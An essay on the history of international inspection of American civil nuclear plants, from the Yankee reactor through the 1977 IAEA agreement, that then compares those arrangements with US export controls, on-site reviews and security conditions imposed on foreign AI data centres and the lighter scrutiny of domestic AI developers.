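The complaint about military plants challenged the value of the whole exercise. The United States made plutonium for weapons in reactors at Hanford and Savannah River, which no inspector visited, and did not need Yankee's. Inspectors could have found every gram of Yankee's plutonium in place whether the United States was doubling its arsenal or dismantling it, so their report gave no information about American weapons.

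The same report on a Japanese reactor would have been informative. Japan had no weapons plants, so if its government had wanted a bomb, it might have taken plutonium from a civil reactor. A clean inspection would have been some evidence that it was not doing so. More visits to Yankee could not have made the American inspections equally informative.

India suggested in 1956 that nobody would need to inspect ore, equipment or reactors if all plants for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion and for separating plutonium came under international control. In 1963 Bhabha told the Conference that India would finish its own separation plant in 1965 and would place it under safeguards if all other countries did the same. India risked little by offering this, since the nuclear powers were not going to open their weapons plants. But the proposal applied one rule to every country, and the rule covered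 the plants that mattered most. The United States came closest to meeting it at West Valley, but that was a civil plant, and the team was there to follow Yankee's fuel.

American officials could reply that they had never offered to verify anything about their weapons. Fisher had said so in Geneva. Seaborg told Congress that the purpose was partly to show that the United States believed the Agency's system was reasonable and effective. On this view, the inspections were meant to show that the United States would bear the same burden it asked of others, and the existence of Hanford was irrelevant.

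The reply is sound for individual plants but weaker for the country as a whole. Inspectors could enter Yankee at any time without notice, which was the most the rules required of any reactor in the world, and West Valley had a resident team for eight weeks. But the 1963 agreement put thirteen reactors in Japan under Agency inspection, most of them very small, while the United States, with a far larger industry, had only four under inspection at any one time and had chosen them itself. The inspections showed that an American company could tolerate the burden, but they didn't show that the two countries shared it equally.

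The reply also did not address critics who wanted equal obligation. In March 1967, Frank Judd, a member of Parliament, asked whether Britain would open its nuclear research and production establishments to inspectors to win support for a non-proliferation treaty. Rodgers answered with the example of one civil power station, Bradwell.

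## The 1967 offer to open nearly all civil plants

By 1967 the United States was asking other countries to accept more inspection than it allowed at home, where four reactors were inspected. It was negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Soviet Union. Under the treaty, states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 would count as nuclear-weapon states. All other parties, the non-nuclear-weapon states, would have to give up nuclear weapons and accept the Agency's safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

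Before the treaty, any country that built and fuelled its own reactors could keep inspectors out. The treaty would end that freedom for non-nuclear-weapon states but not for the nuclear powers. A West German company making reactor fuel would have inspectors in its factory for as long as West Germany stayed in the treaty, while its American competitors would never have to admit any. The agreement covering Yankee and three small government reactors did little to address this inequality, because it did not extend to fuel factories and was due to expire in 1969.

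### What Japan and the European Community objected to

According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community feared that inspections might interfere with the efficient running of their plants, and that inspectors who saw the plants and their records might give away industrial secrets. Critics had hardly raised either concern in 1960, but by late 1967 the dispute over safeguards had become a serious obstacle to the treaty.

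A formerly secret American history of the negotiations, which the State Department released in 2018, describes the objections. In September 1967 the Soviet delegation proposed a safeguards article that covered plants as well as the material in them. Japan's ambassador in Geneva, Tanaka, told Adrian Fisher that Japanese industry disliked the Agency's existing rules. He feared that the Soviet text would freeze those rules and let the Soviet Union demand inspection of every plant. Tanaka accepted that inspectors might have to enter a plant to check its material, but he wanted the treaty to mention only checks on the flow of material.

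West Germany and Italy also wanted to protect Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which ran its own safeguards in those two countries and in France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Euratom owned all the fissionable material for peaceful use in its member countries. Even officials of the host country needed Euratom's agreement to enter four of its facilities. Soviet officials called Euratom's checks "self-inspection". The West Germans wanted the Agency to verify Euratom's system instead of running a second one alongside it. By November Fisher thought they meant that no Agency inspector should enter the Community.

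France made the problem worse because it had nuclear weapons and did not intend to sign. Roberto Gaja, a senior official in the Italian foreign ministry, warned that France might escape Euratom's controls too and then attract nuclear investment from its neighbours. Assistant Secretary of State Leddy doubted that investment would move for that reason. Gaja also said that Italy's constitution prohibited treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return.

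These were predictions, since the Agency had inspected few commercial plants anywhere. The visits to Yankee gave some reassurance, but Yankee was a power station, and manufacturers were more likely to have secrets in making or enriching fuel. Neither American agreement had opened a fuel fabrication or enrichment plant to inspectors.

The obvious remedy was a safeguards article that applied to every party. The Soviet Union refused, and Leddy told Gaja that insisting on universal coverage would prevent any agreement on the article. In November the West German government suggested that states refusing safeguards should not share in the treaty's rights. Fisher advised Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the Soviet Union would clearly reject this and that France would see it as a provocation.

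The remaining option was a voluntary offer, which Canada had already asked for. In September its representative told NATO's council that Canada would reconsider its objection to discriminatory safeguards if the United States and Britain publicly promised to accept safeguards on their own peaceful nuclear activities.

### Johnson's offer of 2 December

President Johnson made the offer in a speech on 2 December 1967. He said the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it was unwilling to accept itself. Once safeguards applied under the treaty, the United States would let the Agency inspect all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain's disarmament minister, Fred Mulley, made a similar offer two days later.

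The offer covered the whole civil industry, including the fuel factories that most concerned foreign competitors, and clearly excluded the weapons plants. Whether it covered less clear-cut facilities would depend on who applied the phrase "direct national security significance". The agreement that later carried out the offer gave that decision to the United States alone.

Allied leaders responded warmly. Italy's president, Giuseppe Saragat, welcomed the speech at once, and Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, called it "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls". Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger sent Johnson a cordial letter but did not expect the Soviet Union to follow the American example.

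The welcome did not immediately produce agreement on the treaty. When NATO's council met on 6 December, Wilhelm Grewe, the West German ambassador, still asked for assurances that safeguards would be "reciprocal and non-discriminatory". He also wanted safeguards to cover only materials and asked for two guarantees about Euratom's future talks with the Agency. Italy could not support any of the three drafts of the safeguards article then under discussion.

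The speech may have changed so little at first because the allies already knew of the offer. On 13 September Grewe had told the same council that an Anglo-American safeguards offer made the discrimination in the American draft less serious. Johnson's speech made the offer a public commitment, but the West German government had already taken most of what it offered into account.

The commitment had more effect in Washington. On 5 December Philip Farley, a State Department official, proposed replacing the safeguards article with a general statement that safeguards were desirable. He argued that the article would add little assurance, because inspectors would see only declared plants, and that it would make the treaty more discriminatory. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency opposed him, partly because the President had now made his offer publicly. It also argued that states needed safeguards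 to reassure them about their rivals. Egypt, for example, would remain suspicious of Israel unless inspectors checked Israeli plants.

The draft treaty of 18 January 1968 kept the safeguards article. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation calls the American and British offers "instrumental" in winning over key industrial countries, and cites public statements by West Germany, Japan and others about the offers' importance. Canada's condition in September supports this judgement, because an ally was asking for such an offer before the offers were public.

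However, the offers alone were not enough. West Germany and Italy ratified the treaty only in 1975, two years after Euratom and its non-nuclear members had signed a joint safeguards agreement with the Agency. Japan ratified in June 1976, three months before the Agency's Board approved the agreement that would carry out Johnson's offer. All three governments joined relying on an American promise, before any plant had been inspected under it.

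### The cost problem and Australia's solution

After the treaty came into force in March 1970, a committee of nearly 50 governments met in Vienna to work out what the new safeguards agreements should contain. One of its hardest questions was how to pay for the inspections. The American and British offers covered as many plants as all the non-nuclear-weapon states had combined, so inspecting every plant offered would have doubled the Agency's safeguards budget. The extra money would have done little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, since both countries already had them.

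Australia proposed a cheaper way to achieve the offers' purpose. The Agency would fully inspect only those American and British plants that were of advanced design or sensitive in international competition, and would apply less than full inspection to the rest. Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed the proposal, which is good evidence that their complaint was commercial. A West German fuel company had an interest in inspections at rival American factories but gained nothing from inspections at an ageing research reactor.

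The proposal kept full inspection for some of the plants that were most demanding to inspect. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements" Supplementing the Agreement* (1979), on the British offer, gives worked examples of how much routine inspection different plants needed. The figures below are the Agency's share, and Euratom's inspectors would spend about the same amount of time.

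| Type of plant | Throughput in a year | Agency inspection, in person-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Power station with graphite-moderated reactors | 120 tonnes of natural uranium, or 39 tonnes of slightly enriched uranium | 48 |
| Factory making mixed plutonium and uranium fuel | 300 kg of plutonium | 500 |
| Plant reprocessing fuel from fast reactors | 1,000 kg of plutonium | 630 |

One reprocessing plant therefore took as much of the Agency's time as thirteen power stations. Australia's approach saved money mainly because the Agency did not have to inspect the many ordinary plants.

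Australia and several other states also wanted every eligible American plant to bear some of the burden of inspection. The governments discussed requiring plants not under full inspection to submit design information, let inspectors check it on site, keep accounts of their material and submit reports. The Agency feared that paperwork from so many plants would overwhelm its staff, so the final arrangement let the Agency decide which of these plants, if any, had to meet the requirements. A protocol to the main agreement set out the rules for this lighter regime.

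### How the 1977 agreement works

The United States and the Agency signed the agreement on 18 November 1977. It works in five steps:

1. **The United States lists eligible facilities.** These are the plants that it considers free of any link to activities of direct national security significance. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, which licenses civil plants, every plant it licenses goes on the list unless the government has found such a link.
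2. **The Agency selects facilities from the list.** It alone decides which ones to inspect. It must take account of the American government's duty to treat similar American companies alike, since inspecting one manufacturer and not its rival would create at home the same disadvantage that foreign companies feared.
3. **The two sides settle the details.** The operator describes the plant and the flow of material through it, and the United States and the Agency write an attachment specifying how inspections there will work. They aim to finish within 90 days, but the Agency can start inspecting sooner.
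4. **Inspectors check the material.** They must follow the same procedures as at similar plants in non-nuclear-weapon states. They audit the accounts, take their own measurements and calculate how much material is unaccounted for, with the margin of error.
5. **The United States can end the inspections.** It may remove a plant from the list at any time, normally after telling the Agency in advance what material is inside. In exceptional circumstances it can skip the advance notice. It may also move material from an inspected plant to an unlisted one after notifying the Agency, and safeguards on the material then stop.

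The fourth step made the agreement useful as a demonstration, because a Japanese company could learn nothing from an American company's experience if inspectors worked differently in the two countries.

The agreement also protects industrial secrets. An operator's most sensitive design documents can stay in the United States, where inspectors come to read them. Washington can ask the Agency to draw an accounting boundary around a secret process, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out without studying the process. Non-nuclear-weapon states received the same protections in their own agreements, which also directed the Agency to concentrate on the flow of material at certain strategic points, much as Tanaka had wanted in 1967.

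The procedures inside a plant were therefore nearly identical for both groups of states, but their obligations were very different.

| Term | Non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty | United States under the 1977 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All nuclear material in all peaceful activities | Material in the plants that the Agency selects from the American list |
| What inspectors try to detect | Diversion of material to nuclear explosives | Removal of material without following the agreement's procedures |
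| Using the material in weapons | Forbidden | Not forbidden by the agreement, if the United States gives notice before withdrawing it |
| Ending safeguards at a working civil plant | Not allowed | Allowed at any time |
| Duration | As long as the state stays in the treaty | The same, but either side can leave on six months' notice if they fail to agree on changes that one of them wants |

Under the second row, an inspector who found 100 kilograms of plutonium missing from an American plant would ask whether the United States had reported its removal. If it had, there would be no breach, even if the plutonium was going to a weapons factory.

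The agreement for Yankee had required a pledge of peaceful use and replacement of most plutonium that left inspection. The 1977 agreement was weaker in this respect because it generally required neither. It still preserved some older commitments, because it suspended earlier safeguards agreements only if an equivalent amount of material stayed under inspection. To meet one of these commitments, which concerned two kilograms of plutonium, the Agency in August 1981 selected for inspection a closed government research reactor where plutonium was stored.

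Such loose terms were acceptable because of the agreement's purpose. According to the preamble, it was meant to show non-nuclear-weapon states that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. An inspection could serve that purpose by taking up an American company's time and exposing its plant to outsiders, whatever the government later did with the material.

### The first selections

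The Senate consented to the agreement unanimously in July 1980, more than two years after receiving it. When the agreement entered into force on 9 December, thirteen years after Johnson's speech, the United States gave the Agency a list of more than 200 eligible facilities.

In early 1981 the Agency selected two commercial power reactors and one commercial fuel factory from the list for full inspection. These three plants made up at most 1.5 per cent of the list. A year later the Agency chose two more fuel factories for the lighter regime of records and reports.

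Until 1988 the Agency replaced the inspected plants about every two years with two other reactors and another fuel factory. By the end of 1984 every commercial American plant that made fuel for power reactors had come under either full inspection or the lighter regime. The offer had thus reached all of one competitive industry, while most power reactors had never been inspected, which was roughly the balance Australia had proposed.

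The most demanding test was at the Portsmouth Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant in Ohio. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and their designs are commercial secrets that could also help someone make a bomb. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had their own centrifuge company, Urenco, so their governments had an interest in how the Agency treated an American competitor. The United States added Portsmouth to the list in July 1983, and the Agency selected it the next month. Inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls without notice, but only a limited number of times.

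The inspections ended in July 1985, after the Department of Energy cancelled the project and removed the nuclear material. The United States then took the plant off the list. There is no sign that it did so to avoid inspection. The two years of inspections at Portsmouth showed how inspectors would work at such a plant, but they did not show how a centrifuge business would fare under permanent safeguards.

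In September 1993 President Clinton announced that the United States would place material from its weapons programme under Agency safeguards once it was no longer needed for defence. Highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium at Hanford then came under inspection. This went beyond Johnson's offer because it let inspectors check some material from a military stockpile. They still could not see the rest of the stockpile, and the government decided how much to declare surplus.

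### The offers of the other nuclear powers

Britain's agreement with the Agency and Euratom took effect on 14 August 1978, more than two years before the American one. As in the American agreement, the government listed eligible plants and the Agency chose which of them to inspect. According to the European Commission, the agreement's rules would lead to safeguards in Britain similar to those applied under similar conditions in other states under Euratom and Agency inspection. The new offer covered British civil plants generally, while the earlier one had covered a single power station, Bradwell.

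France followed with an agreement that took effect in 1981, the Soviet Union in 1985 and China in 1989. France and China accepted inspectors before they joined the treaty in 1992. In 1967 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had predicted that safeguards in other countries would put pressure on the Soviet Union to accept them at home. The Soviet agreement came more than seventeen years later, too late to attribute confidently to Johnson's offer. But with it, the Soviet government accepted the principle of inspection, after refusing in 1964 to open even one large civil reactor.

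All five powers made these arrangements to ease concern that the treaty was discriminatory, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024). They have also signed versions of the additional protocol, a later agreement that gives the Agency more information and wider access. The NRC's *Regulatory Changes to Implement the Additional Protocol to the US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2008) states that the American version lets inspectors enter all buildings at the site of a selected facility at short notice. They can take environmental samples only where the American government specifically authorises it.

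### Inspections in the United States now

The Agency now inspects one of the nearly 300 U.S. facilities on the eligible list. That count comes from the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*, a set of questions and answers last revised in December 2020 and still on the NRC's website in April 2026. The facility is K-Area Material Storage, a vault at Savannah River, South Carolina, that holds surplus plutonium for the Department of Energy.

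The vault is inside a former military reactor where inspectors now work. The United States would not have let them enter the building when it opened Yankee, and the reactor is one of the four whose design Seaborg wanted to keep from inspectors in 1964.

Four commercial plants report to the Agency but are not routinely inspected. Three of them make reactor fuel, in Washington State, South Carolina and North Carolina. The fourth is Urenco's centrifuge plant in New Mexico. No American power reactor is under inspection.

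About 20 American facilities have come under inspection since 1980. Another NRC page lists thirteen commercial facilities between 1980 and 2005: six power reactors, five fuel factories and two projects that diluted highly enriched uranium. The question-and-answer page lists twelve and doesn't explain the difference. The commercial part of the demonstration has largely ended.

The terms of a visit are also easier for the host than they were at Yankee, where an inspector could arrive unannounced. The Agency now normally tells the State Department in advance, and an NRC employee accompanies inspectors at plants the NRC licenses. The government can shield equipment or information it considers sensitive, but the operator must then make a reasonable effort to provide the necessary data another way.

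In 2025 the IAEA reported that it had applied safeguards in all five nuclear-weapon states in 2024. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the Agency found that material in the selected facilities had either stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards in a way that the agreements allowed. For India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty and have only particular plants or materials under safeguards, the Agency concluded that the material and facilities had remained in peaceful activities. The finding for the nuclear-weapon states includes material that left safeguards because those states have the right to take material back, so a clean report on an American plant does not rule out that the material went into a weapon.

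### Which complaints the wider offer met

The offer came closest to meeting the complaint about commercial disadvantage, because American companies had to accept the same procedures as their foreign competitors if the Agency selected them. In the 1980s the Agency selected fuel-making and enrichment plants, where competition mattered most. Japan, West Germany and Italy are unlikely to have expected an identical burden, since they had endorsed a scheme that left most American plants without full inspection.

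However, an American power company with one reactor had a small chance of being inspected for a couple of years, while a Japanese company with the same reactor faced inspection for as long as it operated. The burden was equal only while the American plant was selected for inspection. The gap is wider now that no American commercial plant has routine inspections. This may matter less than it would have in 1967, because industry abroad has had decades to learn how burdensome safeguards are, but the American example no longer adds much to what it knows.

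The 1960 complaint that only countries dependent on outside supply faced inspection also lost much of its force, though more because of the treaty than the offer. An industrial country such as West Germany could no longer avoid inspection by making its own reactors and fuel, so inspection depended on whether a state had nuclear weapons rather than on whether it needed imports. Critics could fairly reply that the new division was even harder to cross, because a country could build its own fuel industry but could not become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

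On sovereignty, the offer gave other governments a precedent for admitting inspectors to a great power's most advanced plants, but only a conditional one, because the United States kept the right to close any plant to inspectors. The offer did nothing for poorer countries that feared safeguards would slow their development, except that Australia kept the inspection of American and British plants from doubling the safeguards budget.

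Military plants remained outside the offer, as Johnson had said they would. Some of the countries that gained most from the offer still regard the arrangement as unequal for this reason. Japan, Germany and Australia belong to the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of non-nuclear-weapon states. In a 2025 paper, the group pointed out that such states demonstrate their compliance through safeguards under detailed, legally binding agreements with the Agency, while nuclear-weapon states have no specific mechanism for showing that they are carrying out their own treaty duty to pursue disarmament. The think tank BASIC (2026) makes the same comparison and concludes that the nuclear powers' own reports have become the main way to judge their progress.

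The group's objection would stand even if the Agency inspected all of the nearly 300 eligible American plants. Those inspections would equalise the burden on civil industry, but they would not verify disarmament or prevent the United States from making weapons. Bhabha had similarly argued in 1960 that safeguards should accompany nuclear disarmament, and India never joined the treaty.

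## What the United States asks of foreign AI data centres and accepts at home

The reactor offers made sense because the United States was asking other countries to accept inspections that it did not have at home. An offer on AI would need a similar imbalance as its starting point. Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips, which they install by the thousand in data centres. The chips and the data centres together make up AI compute. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the most advanced chips, and the US government decides which foreign customers can buy them.

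The government has used this position to ask foreign data centres to provide security plans and customer lists and to admit American officials. None of the main arrangements for overseeing AI developers in the United States lets a foreign inspector into a data centre. To that extent, the asymmetry of 1960 has returned. But the American conditions are mostly meant to keep chips and computing power away from China, whereas the Agency's inspectors checked whether states kept a promise of peaceful use.

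### Export licences and the rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions also apply to Chinese companies abroad. In guidance issued in May 2026, the Bureau reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

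Such companies could still rent time on the chips they could not buy. The Bureau had advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on American chips in a third country without anyone needing a licence for the rental.

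The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows this gap. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, as a recent executive order requires. Its main provisions are:

- **Remote access:** Suppliers need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies from the embargoed countries or Macau.
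- **Five more countries:** Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States.
- **Checks on customers:** Chip exporters and data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers, including indirectly.
- **Penalties for host countries:** The Commerce Department may respond to governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

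The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is roughly how many trillion operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 15,840. About 760 H100s would therefore reach the threshold (12,000,000 ÷ 15,840), far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips in a large training cluster.

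Splitting the work between sites does not avoid the limit, because the rule adds together data centres that share resources over a network. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that were already serving them above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

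The same rule restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. It also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for some countries. The Bureau had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

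China can buy some chips under conditions set by a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026). Shipments of a licensed product to China and Macau are capped at half of what the seller ships to American customers. Under the rule, an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the applicant must list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

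None of this applies to an ordinary sale inside the United States. The November rule refers to data centres "wherever located", but suppliers need a licence only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. Nvidia therefore doesn't need one to sell chips to a data centre in Virginia.

The government cannot tell from licences and customer checks where a chip is after delivery. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring them.

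### American inspectors under the validated end-user programme

The closest counterpart to reactor inspection was a programme that the Commerce Department created on 2 October 2024. Foreign data centres could apply for validated end-user status, which let them receive advanced chips without a licence for each shipment. The rule in the Federal Register (2024) required the host government to assure the United States that the technology would be used safely and securely. It also listed conditions that the department might set, such as denying access to people working for blacklisted organisations and limiting the computing power sold to countries of concern.

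Applicants had to agree to on-site reviews by American officials. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* also called for a list of current and potential customers, unless the law prevented disclosure, and a plan for keeping Chinese equipment out of the data centre. After approval, they had to report every six months under the bureau's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*.

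The programme used much the same tools as the Agency's first reactor rules.

| Measure | Agency rules for reactors, 1961 | American programme for data centres, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Review beforehand | Plans of the reactor | Plans for physical security, cybersecurity, staff access and networks |
| Records | Reactor operation and nuclear material | Chips received and compliance with the programme |
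| Regular reports | Normally two a year | Two a year, covering chips in stock, how the data centre uses them, and its customers |
| Visits | By the Agency's inspectors, with a maximum number of routine visits | By American officials on request, with no stated maximum |
| Main sanction | Loss of assistance and return of supplies | Suspension or loss of approved status |

The reports revealed more about a company's business than reactor safeguards did. The Agency wanted to know how much plutonium Yankee had made, but not who bought its electricity. A data centre's owner had to tell a foreign government who its customers were and what they were doing with the chips. That is valuable commercial information for a cloud company, and some of its largest competitors were based in the country receiving it.

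Under the 2024 programme, the supplier did the checking, as it had under the bilateral safeguards of the 1950s. But the programme had no counterpart to the IAEA that could later take over its inspections.

The November rule appears to have ended the programme. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter based on a reading of the whole rule, reports that the November rule removed the framework for data centres. The rule did amend the part of the export regulations that contained the programme. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still listed the programme's guidelines in July 2026. The programme predated the Diffusion Rule by three months, so rescinding the Diffusion Rule did not in itself require ending the programme. If Gayed is right, the clearest written American demand for on-site inspection is no longer in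 force, although the government can still set similar conditions in individual licences and agreements.

### The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

In May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced an AI partnership that included a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, planned to start at one gigawatt and grow to five. The Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* said that the project would meet "robust US security standards". KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* quotes the White House as saying that the UAE would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and protect American technology from diversion.

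The UAE also promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE. This is the agreement's most explicit form of reciprocity, but it is financial, and the UAE has no announced right to check what happens inside the American data centres.

The two governments had earlier become involved in a private deal. In April 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced a $1.5 billion partnership backed by what the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The embassy calls the UAE "an active partner in safeguarding American technology" and cites such commitments as a reason for American regulators to trust the country.

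Saudi Arabia reached its own agreement on AI with the United States in November 2025. That month the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi state-backed company Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

The United States kept attaching conditions after the announcements. At a working-group meeting on 26 March 2026, American officials called their commitments "ironclad" but tied the UAE's continued access to chips to "demonstrable security compliance", according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*. Gulf governments have treated such terms as a condition of getting the chips. In 1960 the countries that supported the Agency's rules took a similar view of the terms for getting reactor fuel, and complaints that the rules were discriminatory came mostly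 from others.

### What American developers accept at home

American AI developers do face outside scrutiny, some of it from abroad. The table sets out the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who checks | What they examine | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US government | AI models, sometimes before release | Yes |
| Testing by the AI Security Institute | British government | AI models, sometimes before release | Yes |
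| California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026 | State officials | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | No |
| The European Union's AI Act | European Commission | Documents, models and, if needed, source code | Only by keeping its models off the European market |

The first two arrangements are voluntary. In August 2024 the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute, then under a different name, access to major new models before and after release. The British institute has also tested American models. Its staff work for a foreign government, so American AI is already open to foreign inspection in a limited sense. But they test how a model behaves, which they can do over a network. They do not count chips or check what else a data centre is running.

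The California law requires large developers to publish how they manage the most serious risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it gives other countries no role.

Among foreign regulators, the European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict the model's sale in Europe. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an evaluation, it can request access through a software interface or other technical means, but the Act's evaluation provisions do not give officials a right to enter a data centre in the United States.

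The Commission controls access to European customers, which gives it leverage like that of a reactor supplier in 1960. The Act's requirements also apply to European developers, so an American company's compliance does not show that the United States has volunteered for anything.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report the location and total computing power of very large computer clusters to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even that order did not provide for any foreign or international check on the reports.

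### The complaint of discrimination

China has made the complaint most directly. In June 2025 its Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of introducing "discriminatory" measures against China, citing American guidance on AI chips as an example. The European Union objected to the Diffusion Rule when it appeared in January 2025, because it gave some member states unrestricted access to chips but limited others. Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". Morrison Foerster attributes the later decision not to enforce the rule partly to protests from industry and American allies.

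These objections are about access to chips. Critics of the Agency's rules in 1960 could usually get a reactor if they accepted inspectors, and they objected to the inspectors. Opening an American data centre to inspection would not help a Chinese company that Washington refuses to supply, and it would not have helped Poland or Portugal under the Diffusion Rule. An inspection offer could address only the complaints of buyers who have the chips but resent the conditions, and those buyers have complained less.

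The United States defends the controls as a way to prevent diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the five additional countries because they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and warned that rivals could use advanced AI to develop weapons or conduct cyber-espionage. Its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the purpose as stopping companies from getting round existing controls through data centres in third countries.

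This explains why the United States treats a data centre in Malaysia differently from one in Virginia, since chips in Virginia have not left the country. It also offers a partial defence of the exemption for American companies, because American courts can reach a parent company in the United States and its supplier must still report the sale (monthly, according to Gayed). But if two data centres on the same street in Malaysia ordered the same chips, only the one with a local owner would need a licence. The November rule is therefore unequal on paper, whereas Bhabha had complained of rules that were equal on paper but unequal in practice.

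The United States is seeking commercial advantage through these terms as well as security. The UAE's promise to finance equally large data centres in the United States does nothing to keep chips out of China. The January rule requires exporters to show that sales to China will not take manufacturing capacity away from American customers. A foreign competitor therefore has some reason to doubt that the rules are meant only to prevent diversion.

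### The missing shared pledge

Fisher's principle of "the same inspection" worked because Japan could promise to use its American supplies peacefully, and the United States could promise the same for a few named reactors. Inspectors could then check the same thing in both countries, namely whether the nuclear material was where it should be.

An American official visiting a data centre in Abu Dhabi would want to know whether the chips were still there and whether Chinese companies were using them. An inspector could ask the same questions in Virginia, but the answers would mainly interest the US government. The UAE has not asked the United States to keep American chips away from China, so a clean report would address a concern that the UAE has not raised.

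The report would also not show that American AI was peaceful. The United States restricts rivals' access to chips partly because the chips have military uses, but it has made no general promise to keep its own AI compute out of military work. A military project that an inspector found in an American data centre would therefore not be a breach.

American export rules barred data centres in the validated end-user programme from using their chips for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, among other prohibited activities. The United States could make the same promise at home about chemical and biological weapons without giving anything up, because it has already renounced them by treaty. It could not rule out nuclear weapons work across the whole country, but it could exclude such work from a few named commercial data centres, much as it excluded military work from Yankee.

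A country can accept inspection without promising peaceful use, as the United States did under the 1977 agreement. An American cloud company could likewise let foreign officials review its records and customer list, to show that a business can tolerate inspection. That would answer operators of foreign data centres if they complained of an unequal burden.

The 1977 inspections followed procedures that existed because more than a hundred other states had promised not to build nuclear weapons. Companies in those states faced the same inspectors every year, so they could learn from an American company's experience. For AI, the United States would first have to agree with other countries on a promise about the use of AI compute, because otherwise the inspectors would be demonstrating a system that no other country had been asked to join.

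## What an inspection offer for American AI data centres would involve

The United States and China held talks on AI in September 2026, but the reported proposals involved warnings rather than inspections. The United States wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI (Reuters, *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks*, 2026). On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. He wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Chip export controls were not discussed, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Within a week the two sides had agreed to hold a dialogue, with a round in November, and to set up a communication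 channel for AI incidents (Slashdot, *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*, 2026).

The American government has also opposed the kind of international system that inspectors would need. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected international regulation of AI (AFP, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). Six days earlier, a candidate to lead the UN had called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

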